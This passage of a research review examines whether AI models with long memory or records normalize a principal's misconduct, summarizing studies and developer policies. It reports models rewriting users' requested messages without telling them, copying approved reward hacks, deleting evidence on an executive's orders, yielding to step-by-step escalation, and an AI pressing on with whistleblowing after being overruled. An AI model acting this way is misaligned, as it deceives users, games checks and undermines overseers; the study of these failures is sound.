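| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% to 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% |

Compliance rose in all 25 combinations. The relative increases ranged from 15.8%, for GPT-4o-mini with Mem0, to 243.7%, for DeepSeek-V3.2 with LDAgent, which was so large partly because DeepSeek started from a low rate. The increases were about 4 to 22 percentage points, and the models still refused most requests. Systems that stored detailed episodes generally did more harm than Mem0, which keeps more abstract notes. But Mem0 was the worst of the three systems in the study by Bensal and colleagues, so a design that limits one problem may aggravate another.

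To find out which memories were responsible, Guo and colleagues added conversations on a single theme, such as money trouble, illness or loneliness, without changing the requests. They report results for one combination, GPT-4o with LDAgent. Compliance rose mainly for requests that matched the theme and stayed level or fell for the others. This is the best evidence for their explanation, because the theme should not have mattered if extra text only distracted the model from its safety training.

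A model is sometimes right to read a request differently because of what it remembers, just as the veteran clerk is right to consider that the director's paperwork usually arrives late. But a memory can be related to a request without making innocence more likely. Someone with money trouble who asks how to falsify an invoice has a motive that another user may lack. By Bayes' rule, that memory should raise the odds of misconduct or leave them unchanged, but a model that treats it as an excuse lowers them.

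The researchers also looked for this reinterpretation inside Qwen3-8B. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed plainly malicious and plainly harmless prompts, and found a direction that separated the two groups. Harmful requests fell near the malicious end when presented alone, but moved toward the harmless end when memories were added. This shift is consistent with intent legitimation, but adding three harmless sentences could also move the average that way without changing how the model understood the user's purpose. A stricter test would include a comparison in which the added harmless text was about somebody else.

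Phrasing also mattered. Guo and colleagues had a model rewrite harmful requests as each invented person might naturally phrase them. Without memory, Qwen3-235B complied with these about as often as with the original requests, but with memory it complied much more often. The increase was largest for Deborah, who had lost close relatives and friends and relied on the assistant for emotional support. It was small for Evan, whose conversations were mostly about daily routines. Ten invented people are too few to establish a rule, but the contrast suggests that a record of emotional closeness may have some of the effect on a model that friendship has on people.

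Before the model responds, their remedy has the agent pick out any memories that could make the request look justified. The agent keeps these memories but adds a short reminder not to use personal information to excuse or soften a dangerous request. With GPT-4o-mini, compliance fell from 28.7% to 19.6% with MemOS, from 28.5% to 19.4% with MemU, and from 29.7% to 24.1% with A-Mem. The model's ability to answer questions about the user barely changed with MemOS and MemU but dropped noticeably with A-Mem.

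With MemOS and MemU, the reminder cut compliance below the 23.1% that GPT-4o-mini showed with no memory, so it must have done more than cancel the effect of the memories. It probably made the model more cautious in general, and might have done so even with a user it had no memories of. The reminder's success therefore doesn't quite show that intent legitimation causes most of the harm, although Guo and colleagues take it as a sign that it does.

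All five models are old, and newer ones may be more resistant. Each test is a single text request, with no follow-up questions and no tools. An agent that can make payments could do more damage by complying, but it might also have ways to check what the user is doing.

### When the model holds users to their past

A long history can also make a model less obliging. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) describes "relational schema lock-in", in which an assistant follows its existing picture of a user instead of the user's current request. Lock-in differs from sycophancy in that the assistant gives too much weight to the user's past wishes rather than their current ones.

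In the main experiment, a simulated executive spent ten exchanges discussing a decision to remove a senior employee called Alex. Depending on the run, he stood by the decision, wavered or came to regret it. He then asked, without giving a reason, for a message that went against the discussion, either an offer to take Alex back or an announcement that ruled it out. Yang ran this 45 times with each of six models and also checked whether their messages contained changes nobody had requested.

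| Model | Messages written, out of 45 | Of these, altered without request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 9 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45 | 9 |

Five of the six models also received the same requests without the history and wrote all 130 messages, so the history changed their behavior. With the history, Claude usually withheld the message and asked for an explanation, while Kimi tended to refuse outright. DeepSeek almost always wrote the message but often added an apology or a conciliatory passage. When Yang asked for their opinion, nearly all the models, including GPT-5.5, gave one based on the earlier discussion. They differed mainly in whether they acted on that opinion without being asked.

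A second scenario produced more serious changes. A founder talked through a plan to list his company on the stock market, decided to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board. The model wrote that email in only 9 of 90 responses. In 45 it withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one that described the listing as merely paused or delayed.

People may not notice such a substitution. Yang asked 360 participants to cancel an investment with the help of an assistant whose responses he had scripted. When the assistant complied, 88% sent the cancellation letter. In another group of 60, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and 45 people sent it. Eleven of those 45 said afterward that they had wanted to cancel. This group rated its assistant no pushier than the group with the compliant assistant rated theirs. When the assistant objected openly, fewer people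 sent a letter, but everyone who did sent the one they had asked for.

Some of this behavior is reasonable. Like Claude, a good clerk might well ask what had changed if the director reversed himself without explanation. Rewriting his letter without telling him is much harder to defend. Comparing each instruction with the user's past could even help expose misconduct, because the model should notice when an instruction is out of character.

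But rehiring Alex was not improper. The models reacted to a departure from the principal's own record, and that kind of baseline drifts over time. If a director has approved odd invoices by hand for years, approving another is consistent with his record. A model might let it pass, but that is a guess, because Yang tested only sudden reversals. Yang also kept each history within one conversation, and stored memory may work differently.

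### The histories that nobody has tried

The acquaintances in these experiments are all brief compared with ten years in an accounts office. The students in Jain and colleagues' study chatted for two weeks, and the executive in Yang's for ten exchanges. The chats in *Recalling Too Well* had at most four turns on each side. PS-Bench draws on longer histories but gives the model only three memories at a time. Jain and colleagues expect longer contact to produce stronger mirroring. That is plausible, although in their results a better understanding of the user did not make models more agreeable.

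No user's conduct gets slowly worse in these studies, either. The users hold a false belief, ask for something harmful or change their minds. The Reddit dilemmas come closest to the problem of the long-serving clerk, because the model has to say whether its user behaved badly. But each dilemma is a single quarrel unrelated to the student's history. A direct test would give a model three years of one director's invoices, with growing irregularities, and ask about the latest. For comparison, another copy of the model would see only that invoice and the written rules.

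Such a test should also vary who is asking. In these experiments, the model is nearly always talking to the person whose judgment or conduct is in question, so sycophancy and leniency toward the principal bias its answers in the same direction. In a company, the two can have different effects. If an auditor asks the assistant about the finance director, sycophancy might lead it to share the auditor's suspicions, even if it has years of the director's explanations on file.

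## Experiments on AI models shown a record of wrongdoing

An AI agent that takes over a company's accounts may find years of improper payments in the files. It could treat them as a warning or as normal practice. Treating them as normal would be the closest machine equivalent of normalization of deviance, because the agent would be using past conduct as its baseline instead of the written rule. In 2026 several researchers tested for this by putting misconduct into a model's record and observing what the model did next.

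### Three harmful steps and a fourth decision

For *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) wrote 100 short scenarios in ten fields, including finance, health care and academic integrity. Each scenario listed three harmful actions the model had supposedly just taken and offered four choices for what to do next. The two safe choices were to report the problem and stop, or to pause and ask for a review. The other two continued the harm or made it worse. In one scenario, a student who has bought a leaked exam and planned their studying around it must decide whether to keep using it.

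Seventeen models went through the scenarios twice, first with neutral instructions and then with an added instruction to stay consistent with their earlier conduct. The table shows how often eight of them chose a harmful action.

| Model | Neutral instructions | Told to stay consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
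| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76% | 100% |

A record of harmful actions alone had no visible effect on the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models. The added instruction alone also did little, since no model chose a harmful action more than 8% of the time when the three earlier actions were harmless. These models needed both the instruction and a harmful record, though not always three harmful actions. With the instruction and one harmful action out of three, GPT-5.5 chose harm at most 3% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 did so 44% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro always did. With two harmful actions, GPT-5.5's rate reached 76%.

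Some models added new misconduct to what was already in the record. In one scenario, a graduate student has been discarding inconvenient survey responses, and an adviser asks for the raw data. With neutral instructions, 16 of the 17 models handed it over, but when the added instruction was included, nine chose to backdate a document to make the exclusions look planned.

This looks more like obedience than normalization, because telling a model to stay consistent with three harmful acts comes close to ordering a fourth. A clerk whose manager tells her to handle an invoice the usual way may know that the usual way is wrong, and Rodríguez Salgado did not ask the models whether they thought the acts were wrong. In the theory of moral seduction, auditors also feel pressure to be consistent, but because they do not want to admit an earlier mistake. Within the Anthropic and OpenAI families, the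 smallest models changed least, perhaps because they are worse at picking up and continuing a pattern.

Gemini and DeepSeek look more like cases of normalization, since they often continued the harm without being instructed to. But Gemini's rate of continuing the harm fell from 76% to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado changed the order of the options, so part of that rate came from the order rather than the record. He also varied the record only in combination with the added instruction. Without knowing how often these models would choose harm with neutral instructions and a clean record, we can't say how much the bad record contributed.

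Each model answered each scenario once, with step-by-step reasoning turned off where the provider allowed it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since replaced their models listed in the table.

### Approval as permission

An agent may continue misconduct without being instructed to if the record shows that somebody approved it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no honest solution could pass every test. The rules forbade tricks, such as returning the wrong answer for that one test, and required agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task.

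Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When they worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, they could open a shared file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labeled accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

A teammate's cheat shows an agent both how to pass the test and that others have got away with it. To separate these effects, Vaid kept the code the same and changed what the file said about it. When the file listed the cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. When a further line said that an audit had reversed the decision and penalized the cheater, 68% still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw these cheats also cheated. Seeing the method is therefore enough to tempt some agents, and approval makes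 them more likely to cheat.

Approval also had an effect when agents had no example to copy. Of 68 lone agents told only that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 cheated. Of 68 agents in teams who had an empty file and no such sentence, 4 cheated. The shuttle program's paperwork may have had a similar effect. Once Marshall had recorded that the eroded seals were no constraint on future launches, an engineer new to the joint would have found the question officially settled.

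Objections were much less effective when the earlier cheat had been approved. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82% cheated if the file listed it as accepted.

The habit carried over to new work, but mainly within a single conversation. On a second problem with an empty file, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. These notes passed on little of the habit, whereas the memory systems that Bensal and colleagues tested made models more likely to adopt a user's bad norm. This may be because a summary of a coding task can easily leave out how the last agent got past a test, while a memory system picks out the user's opinions to save.

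Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This doesn't show that Claude models in general are reliably immune. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that cheating can pass from small open models to stronger commercial ones. Vaid notes that in those tests the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

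Vaid compares the results with research on people, who break rules more readily when they see others break them with approval. The comparison is limited because people in an office usually take months or years to drift into rule-breaking, and they watch the standard change. These agents were given a file in which the norm was already established, so their situation is closer to that of a new hire at a corrupt company than that of a veteran.

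### Learning the excuse

New hires at corrupt companies learn the excuses along with the practices, according to Anand, Ashforth and Joshi. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested whether AI agents do the same. The researchers put 1,260 agents in teams of three, added a fourth member that they controlled to each team, and gave the agents similar impossible coding tasks. The fourth member announced that it had cheated and that everyone does, said that it had reported the problem honestly, or stayed silent.

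The teammate's message had a small average effect. With a silent teammate, 62.9% of agents cheated. The figure rose to 66.2% after the cheater's message and fell to 55.7% after the honest one. The message could hardly affect four of the seven models, because they either never cheated or nearly always did. It had a larger effect on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which cheated 78% of the time with a silent teammate, 98% after the cheater's message and 45% after the honest one.

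Among the agents that cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal after the cheater's message, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent. Several called it "the team norm" or the team's established practice, though they had heard from only one teammate. Criminologists have long struggled to tell whether friends who break rules lead people to do the same, or whether people already inclined to break rules choose such friends. Ozer and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning teammates at random, which is hard to do with human friends.

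The two Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, never cheated. In 87% to 97% of their final reports, they told the user that the teammate had cheated. Fewer than one person in ten spoke up in the experiment that Dungan and colleagues cite, but the comparison is limited because an AI agent has no job to lose.

Models' obedience also depends on what happened to an earlier rule-breaker. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports how often eight models obeyed a rule after learning what had happened to a peer, with 25 runs for each combination. When the fine for a violation was small, the models obeyed 63% of the time on average if they were told nothing about a peer. That rose to 90% if they learned a peer had paid the fine and fell to 42% if they learned a peer had escaped it. When the fine was large, learning that a peer had escaped it lowered obedience only from 98% to 93%.

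These models reacted to a lucky escape much as people do in experiments on near misses. The reaction may be reasonable, since an escape is some evidence that the authorities rarely enforce the rule. Concluding that the conduct is harmless would be a mistake, but obedience rates can't show whether the models drew that conclusion.

### Inheriting a predecessor's drift

After Challenger, NASA's new managers inherited their predecessors' tolerance for damage. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) created a comparable handover in a simulated investment fund. They told models to maximize profit, then pressed them for 30 rounds to favor low emissions instead. GPT-4o mini, an old model, shifted toward low emissions, while the newer models kept to the profit goal almost perfectly.

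The newer models then took over partway through a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Several of them also drifted, and others identified the right goal but failed to get back to it. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the versions of the test. Models that reasoned before acting generally did better, though not in every setting.

Buying greener stocks barely counts as misconduct, and newer versions of all these models now exist. But a model that starts by reading a record of everything its predecessor did may not see things any more freshly than NASA's new managers did.

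### A model's own earlier verdict

The ten-year clerk has a further difficulty, because she made many of the decisions in the file herself. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether models favor their own past answers. Their method can't be used on people, who can't forget on request what they have just said.

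In one experiment, a model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then got a chance to change its answer, usually after receiving advice from a made-up second model. In half of the trials it could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers had replaced the answer with "xx". Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its mind 32.5% of the time when its answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. The effect disappeared when the researchers credited the first answer to a different model, with rates of about 31% when the answer was hidden and 33% when it was visible.

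When the researchers swapped the model's correct answer on a very easy task for a wrong one, the model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, so it was not just copying. Seeing its own answer seems to have raised its confidence, although the answer contained no new information. The agents in the model by Fryer and colleagues make the same error when they count their past interpretations as evidence.

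Contrary advice, however, influenced the model too much. With the first answer hidden, it shifted the model's confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify, whereas supportive advice shifted it by about the right amount. A model that has approved an invoice might therefore defend the approval when it rereads the file, then abandon it too quickly when somebody objects. It might also drop a correct suspicion too quickly if a dishonest director objected.

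People also favor choices they remember making. In an experiment that Kumaran and colleagues describe, participants judged which way a field of dots was moving, and their later estimates of the exact direction leaned toward their first judgment. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) is more relevant to misconduct than the experiments with dots and latitudes, because it tests how models judge actions. It finds that models judge an action as safer when it appears in the conversation as their own earlier turn.

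In Vaid's experiment, by contrast, all 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when it appeared as a teammate's work, but only 72 of 84 did when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. Models may favor their own answers on questions of fact but follow others on what a group allows. Differences between the models could also explain the discrepancy, since Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview, which newer models replaced long ago.

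### When the earlier exception was justified

A record can mislead a model even if every action in it was proper. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models that decide whether to carry out requests on a user's files. In one task, a model worked through ten files marked for deletion. The seventh was under a legal hold, so deleting it was a violation. In half of the runs, the third file was ordinary. In the other half, it had been under a similar hold that the legal department had since lifted, so deleting it was correct.

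All 13 models committed more violations after the justified exception. Qwen3.5-9B went from 1 violation in 192 runs to 45, and the most affected model, Nemotron-3.5, went from 5.5% to 53%. The effect was tiny in some others, such as Seed-OSS-36B, which went from none to 4 in 1,536.

When the researchers asked models for a one-word verdict before each action, most said the forbidden deletion was allowed. This is the best evidence here that a record can change a model's judgment and not just its willingness to obey. But the models may simply have been confused. In its closing summary, one model attributed the first file's clearance to the second.

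When Tian and colleagues wrote each file's status next to it, at least 87% of the effect disappeared. A clerk could make the same mistake if she paid an unsupported invoice because a similar one turned out to have a contract. A note of which invoice she had checked would help her for the same reason.

A history of legitimate requests can also make a model less likely to comply with an unauthorized one. In an experiment from *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), a user let another person direct an agent within a certain area of work, without stating the limits. That person later asked for something outside the area. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 29.9% of the time with no history and 7.0% after a run of legitimate requests. GPT-5.4's compliance rate fell from 36.2% to 24.5%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 32.2% to 24.2%.

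The two results are compatible if the outcome depends on how closely the bad request resembles the good ones. An out-of-scope request stands out against a history of ordinary ones, while a file under an active hold looks much like one whose hold has ended. If so, experience with an honest director would help a model notice a bizarre payment but could make it more likely to approve a false invoice in the usual format.

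### Requests that worsen by steps

In 2009, people checking estimates of the money in penny jars seemed to accept inflated estimates more readily when the inflation grew slowly, but the result later failed to replicate. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea in a test for AI agents. A simulated employee gives an agent a series of office tasks, most of them harmless, and at some point asks for something dangerous. In one series, the employee has the agent summarize files, explain the approval process for releasing software and correct an outdated figure, then mentions a deadline and asks it to weaken the requirement for human approval.

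The researchers counted a failure only if the file ended up in an unsafe state, whatever the agent said about it. Across nine models, 44.4% of the dangerous requests succeeded. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed least often, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite most often, at 92.9%. Some models with low overall failure rates did much worse in particular series. GPT-5.3 Codex failed 23.1% of the time overall but 72% of the time in the series that built up most slowly.

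In *Boiling the Frog*, dangerous requests succeeded less often in the first turn than in turns three to ten, as the slippery-slope theory predicts. But the early and late requests came from different series, so the late ones may have been harder to recognize as dangerous. The penny-jar experiment avoided this problem by showing both groups the same final estimates. *Boiling the Frog* would need to make an identical request at the start of one series and the end of another.

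The early tasks are also mostly innocent, so they give the agent little wrongdoing to get used to and are more likely to build something like trust. In series with two dangerous requests, where a first violation could have made a second more likely, several models almost never failed, including GPT-5.3 Codex and Kimi K2.6. This is only weak evidence against normalization, because the requests differed in those series too. Each model went through each series only once, and several of the nine models, including these two, now have successors.

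### An employer's order to destroy evidence

In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) used a simulation to test a separate question, whether 16 models would side with their employer over the law. Each model monitored staff messages at an invented financial company, with instructions to protect profits and obey the chief executive. It saw messages from an employee who had found evidence of fraud, planned to tell the authorities and went to meet the chief executive in the basement. The employee then wrote to an absent colleague that he was trapped and bleeding. Finally, the chief executive hinted that he had dealt with the man permanently and ordered the model to delete the man's messages.

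Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times with each model. The models deleted evidence in 105 of the 160 runs, but the rate varied enormously from model to model.

| Runs in which the model deleted evidence | Models |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3, GPT-5.2 |
| 5 of 10 | Grok 4, Kimi K2 Thinking |
| 7 of 10 | Llama 3.3 70B |
| 9 of 10 | DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
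| 10 of 10 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM 4.7, GPT-4.1, Grok 3, Mistral Large, Nova 2 Lite, Nvidia's version of Llama 3.3 |

In only 16 runs did a model try to get help for the injured man, and ten of those were GPT-5.2's.

In 85 of the 105 runs, the models that complied discussed the signs of fraud or violence before deleting the messages, often citing the company's profits as the reason for doing so. With intent legitimation, by contrast, a model complies because its memories make a harmful request look innocent. A closer human parallel to these runs is Betty Vinson at WorldCom, who knew that the accounting entries were wrong and made them anyway.

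Vinson had a family to support and had worked at the company for years, whereas the models had first read about their chief executive a few paragraphs earlier. The simulation therefore tests obedience to an assigned goal, not loyalty that has grown over time. To test loyalty, researchers could borrow the comparison of friends and strangers from the whistleblowing experiments and send a model the same order from two executives, one a stranger and one with a long, friendly history of working with it.

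All 160 runs also used the same story, and small changes to it could affect whether a model complied. GPT-4.1 complied every time with the final version, but in early trials it refused when the chief executive openly admitted to murder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never complied with the final version, but sometimes complied when the evidence of harm was subtler, for instance without the word "bleeding".

The models that refused may have suspected a test. When Rivasseau added a question about this, Claude Sonnet 4 said every time that it was in an evaluation, and GPT-5.2 said so in seven runs out of ten. The question itself may have raised the suspicion, and the scenario resembles one that Anthropic had already published. Rivasseau ran the simulation in January 2026, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested, including all of those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

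## Whether an AI should act on what it remembers of its principal

The models that deleted an employee's messages on a chief executive's orders did too little about wrongdoing, but an AI can also do too much. In 2025 Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that the company's Claude Opus 4 would "try to use an email tool to whistleblow" if it saw someone marketing a drug based on faked data. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities*, he later deleted the post and explained that this happened only in tests with very unusual instructions and unusually free access to tools. *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* quotes Anthropic's advice that such reporting might be right in principle but could misfire if users gave the model "incomplete or misleading information". A long memory can fill gaps in what the model knows, but it can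 also contain misleading information built up over years.

An AI that suspects its principal can object, refuse or report, and each step needs more evidence than the one before. Suppose that a needless question does a twentieth as much harm as an undetected fraud, wrongly withholding a payment does a third as much, and wrongly reporting someone to the police does three times as much. Under the same rule used to decide when the clerk should accuse the finance director, the AI should ask once the probability of fraud passes about 5%, withhold the payment at 25% and report at 75%.

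In the example of the six odd invoices from the first section, an AI that kept all the evidence would ask about the first invoice, refuse to pay the third and report the fifth. An AI that judged each invoice alone would only ask the same question six times. Memory therefore matters much more for refusing and reporting, where mistakes also do the most harm, than it does for asking.

### What a long record could add

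Much apparent misconduct is innocent in context. An assistant with a note that the new accounting software lost purchase orders in March can clear an invoice with no purchase order without troubling anyone. Knowing such context is a veteran clerk's main advantage, and an AI can share it as long as somebody checked what the note records. Experience of legitimate requests can also make an AI more suspicious. It made several models less likely to obey a request outside an agreed area of work. But models also treated irrelevant memories, such as a user's love of hiking, as signs of innocence.

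A pattern of misconduct may also not be visible in a single conversation. A new clerk can open last year's files, but a model without memory has only the information someone gives it. A dishonest director who understood this could split a fraud into many small requests, each harmless by itself. This is probably the best argument for memory, because the AI wouldn't have to judge anyone's character. A simple count of invoices without purchase orders would reveal the pattern.

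The third argument is that an AI has no salary, career or friendship at stake. These matter a great deal to people, as they did to Betty Vinson at WorldCom. Yet even without these pressures, most models in Rivasseau's simulation deleted evidence. Anthropic has also described simulations in which AI agents helped users commit fraud.

An AI with nothing to lose can also be too persistent. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that seemed to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the problem, and a fictional version of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, reviewed the evidence and rejected the concern. Claude then helped an employee challenge the apparent cover-up and coached her on whistleblowing. Anthropic called this "clear misaligned behaviour".

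Many employees would have dropped the matter once the chief executive had ruled on it. Whether that would have been better depends on who was right about the safety test, and an employee's courage in persisting isn't evidence that she was right. Fear is also useful, because an employee who could lose her job over a false accusation has a strong reason to check her facts first. An AI has no such reason unless its training or instructions give it one.

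Although an AI assistant earns no fee itself, a company that sells assistants to businesses has a financial reason not to build one that reports those businesses. Arthur Andersen had a similar reason to tolerate Enron's accounting. This pressure would affect how the developer trains the model, so it would be present from the first day of use.

### What could distort its judgment

Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. The resulting sycophancy can protect a principal as loyalty does. But loyalty between people usually takes time to grow, whereas some models readily tell users who were at fault that they did nothing wrong, without knowing anything else about them. These models are more like a new auditor who wants to keep the client just as much as her predecessor did. Erasing the AI's memory might reduce the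 problem but would not remove it.

Stored summaries, by contrast, reproduce a human weakness almost exactly. A memory system that keeps "invoice approved" but not the invoice behaves like the agents in Fryer and colleagues' model, who remember their interpretation of the evidence but not the evidence itself. This is easier to fix in a machine, because a company can store every document its assistant reads, while the clerk can't recover exactly what she saw and thought three years ago.

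Most of the record comes from the principal, and that problem is harder to fix. Human observers have it too, as Enron's lawyers and auditors did with Fastow. An AI may be worse off, because a clerk can telephone the supplier, while an assistant without the right tools can only ask the director. Honest and dishonest directors would offer an innocent explanation about as readily, so an unchecked explanation has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and six of them on file prove little more than one does.

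Familiarity in the narrow sense may carry over least from people to AI. When people read about the same wrongdoing repeatedly, fading anger accounted for most of the effect of repetition, and a model processes its five-hundredth invoice by the same computation as its first. A model can still attend to the wrong things, as may have happened when stored memories received more weight than the user's question.

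Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, a danger with no close human counterpart, since two clerks at different companies make different ones. Suppose a model watches over 100,000 finance directors, 2% of whom are stealing, and reports 90% of the thieves and 1% of the honest directors. It would correctly report 1,800 people and wrongly report 980, so about a third of its accusations would be false. If the 980 all used an invoice format that the model misread, another copy would accuse them again. The developer could correct every copy at once, but only after somebody noticed the common cause.

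### What developers tell their models

In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, the company accepts that Claude might in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders without permission once it had exhausted its other options. But Anthropic asks Claude to rule this out for now, because it thinks that Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society has not made arrangements for AI whistleblowers. Claude may still raise concerns with the people it works for, suggest alternatives or decline to take part. It may also use a reporting channel that someone with the proper authority has opened to it.

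The constitution also describes how Claude's position differs from that of a human professional. Claude often can't verify whom it is talking to, see the wider situation or remember earlier interactions, and people may try to deceive it. The constitution adds that copies of the same model make correlated choices, so consistent mistakes compound. Long-term memory would help Claude recall earlier interactions, but not determine whether what people had told it was true.

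OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which is built around a chain of command. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes this chain as a framework for deciding which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. The *Model Spec* (2025) allowed the model to pursue only goals that follow from the chain and barred it from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", with whistleblowing as an example. The model could still object, and the document compared it to a conscientious employee who pushes back politely but respects the user's final decision.

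Anthropic's reasons for its ban are partly practical, so the case for it would weaken if Claude had a reliable record and better judgment. OpenAI's 2025 rule concerned which goals a model may have at all, and better memory would not change that. OpenAI itself might still refer a conversation to the police after automated monitoring flagged it and people reviewed it. The conversation had to involve an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety, so a few false invoices would be unlikely to qualify.

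OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and finds the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. A new section on human oversight requires the model to support correction and shutdown and to make any disagreement known. The model also may not get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly, so a model forbidden to blow the whistle presumably couldn't coach an employee to do it instead.

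The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec also has several pages on memory and other context. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes the rule that the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". The model has to weigh how useful a memory is against the chance that it is out of date or misread. It should also separate what a user said from what it inferred, and not treat a one-time request as a standing preference. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that the model should not adopt a perspective merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it.

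These rules address several of the faults that researchers found in memory systems. If a director once approved an invoice without a purchase order, the assistant should not record that he never needs one. In one of the Spec's examples, which is close to the clerk's problem, an agent that pays bills automatically must ask before paying if the bank details have changed.

That example is also easy, since changed bank details are a well-known sign of fraud. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A harder example would be an invoice with the usual bank details but no purchase order, from a director who has explained the last five missing purchase orders. OpenAI also acknowledges, in a passage Cornelißen quotes, that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

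### A reporting channel for machines

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to report more than these rules allow. They argue in *Whistleblowing and the machine* that an AI agent has a duty, in some contexts, to pass on evidence of severe wrongdoing by the organizations that make or deploy it. They are as wary as Anthropic of "random snitching", their term for an agent emailing the authorities on its own initiative. They think the agent should instead report to the organization's own compliance staff, then to an independent auditor and finally to a regulator.

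They point out that an AI has at least two masters. The producer builds or deploys it and can inspect and change its internal workings, while the user gives it tasks and sees only its outward behavior. In their scheme, a report counts as protected whistleblowing only if it concerns the producer. They treat information about a user as a matter of confidentiality, like a doctor's knowledge of a patient, and favor strong privacy protection in the home.

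That line is hard to draw in the case of the finance director's invoices. A report about him might count as whistleblowing if he represents the company that deployed the assistant, but it might be a breach of his privacy if he is only the person typing the requests. The distinction matters a great deal for an AI with a long memory, because most of what it knows about the company may have come from conversations with him.

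A protected report must also meet several other conditions:

- It discloses something that the agent had a duty to keep secret and had privileged access to.
- It goes through an authorized channel.
- It makes a serious allegation that is coherent and that no reliable evidence contradicts.
- It goes to compliance staff first, unless the matter is urgent.

If compliance staff fail to act in time, the case can go to the auditor or regulator. The system replaces the reporting agent's name with a pseudonym, and only designated investigators can look up the agent's identity. A disclosure that breaks secrecy without meeting the conditions can lead to a sanction.

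The evidence condition is weak because it requires only that nothing reliable contradict the allegation. Six unexplained invoices would satisfy it even if the director were honest. Such weak evidence is acceptable for opening an internal inquiry, where someone can call the supplier, but a poor basis for going straight to a regulator. The scheme does keep the logs of an event separate from the agent's account of it, so an investigator could read the evidence without relying on the agent's interpretation.

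Slavkovik and colleagues also leave some legal questions open. A 2019 European Union directive requires channels for reporting breaches of EU law, proper investigation of the reports and protection from retaliation for those who make them. It is unclear whether that protection covers someone who delegates the reporting to an AI, or an engineer who builds a system that escalates evidence automatically. It is also unclear who is liable if the AI wrongly discloses confidential information. The developer, the employer and the person who configured the assistant could each blame the others.

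The proposal is a sketch that nobody has yet built, and producers have reasons to resist it. It would cost money, give attackers a new way to extract secrets and expose things that companies would rather hide. Checking the pop-ups that ask website visitors for consent to collect their data, which Slavkovik and colleagues suggest, might be a better first use than judging a finance director. Studies have found that some sites collect data even when the visitor has not agreed. Software can detect that directly, without judging anyone's character or intentions.

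### A second judgment without the memory

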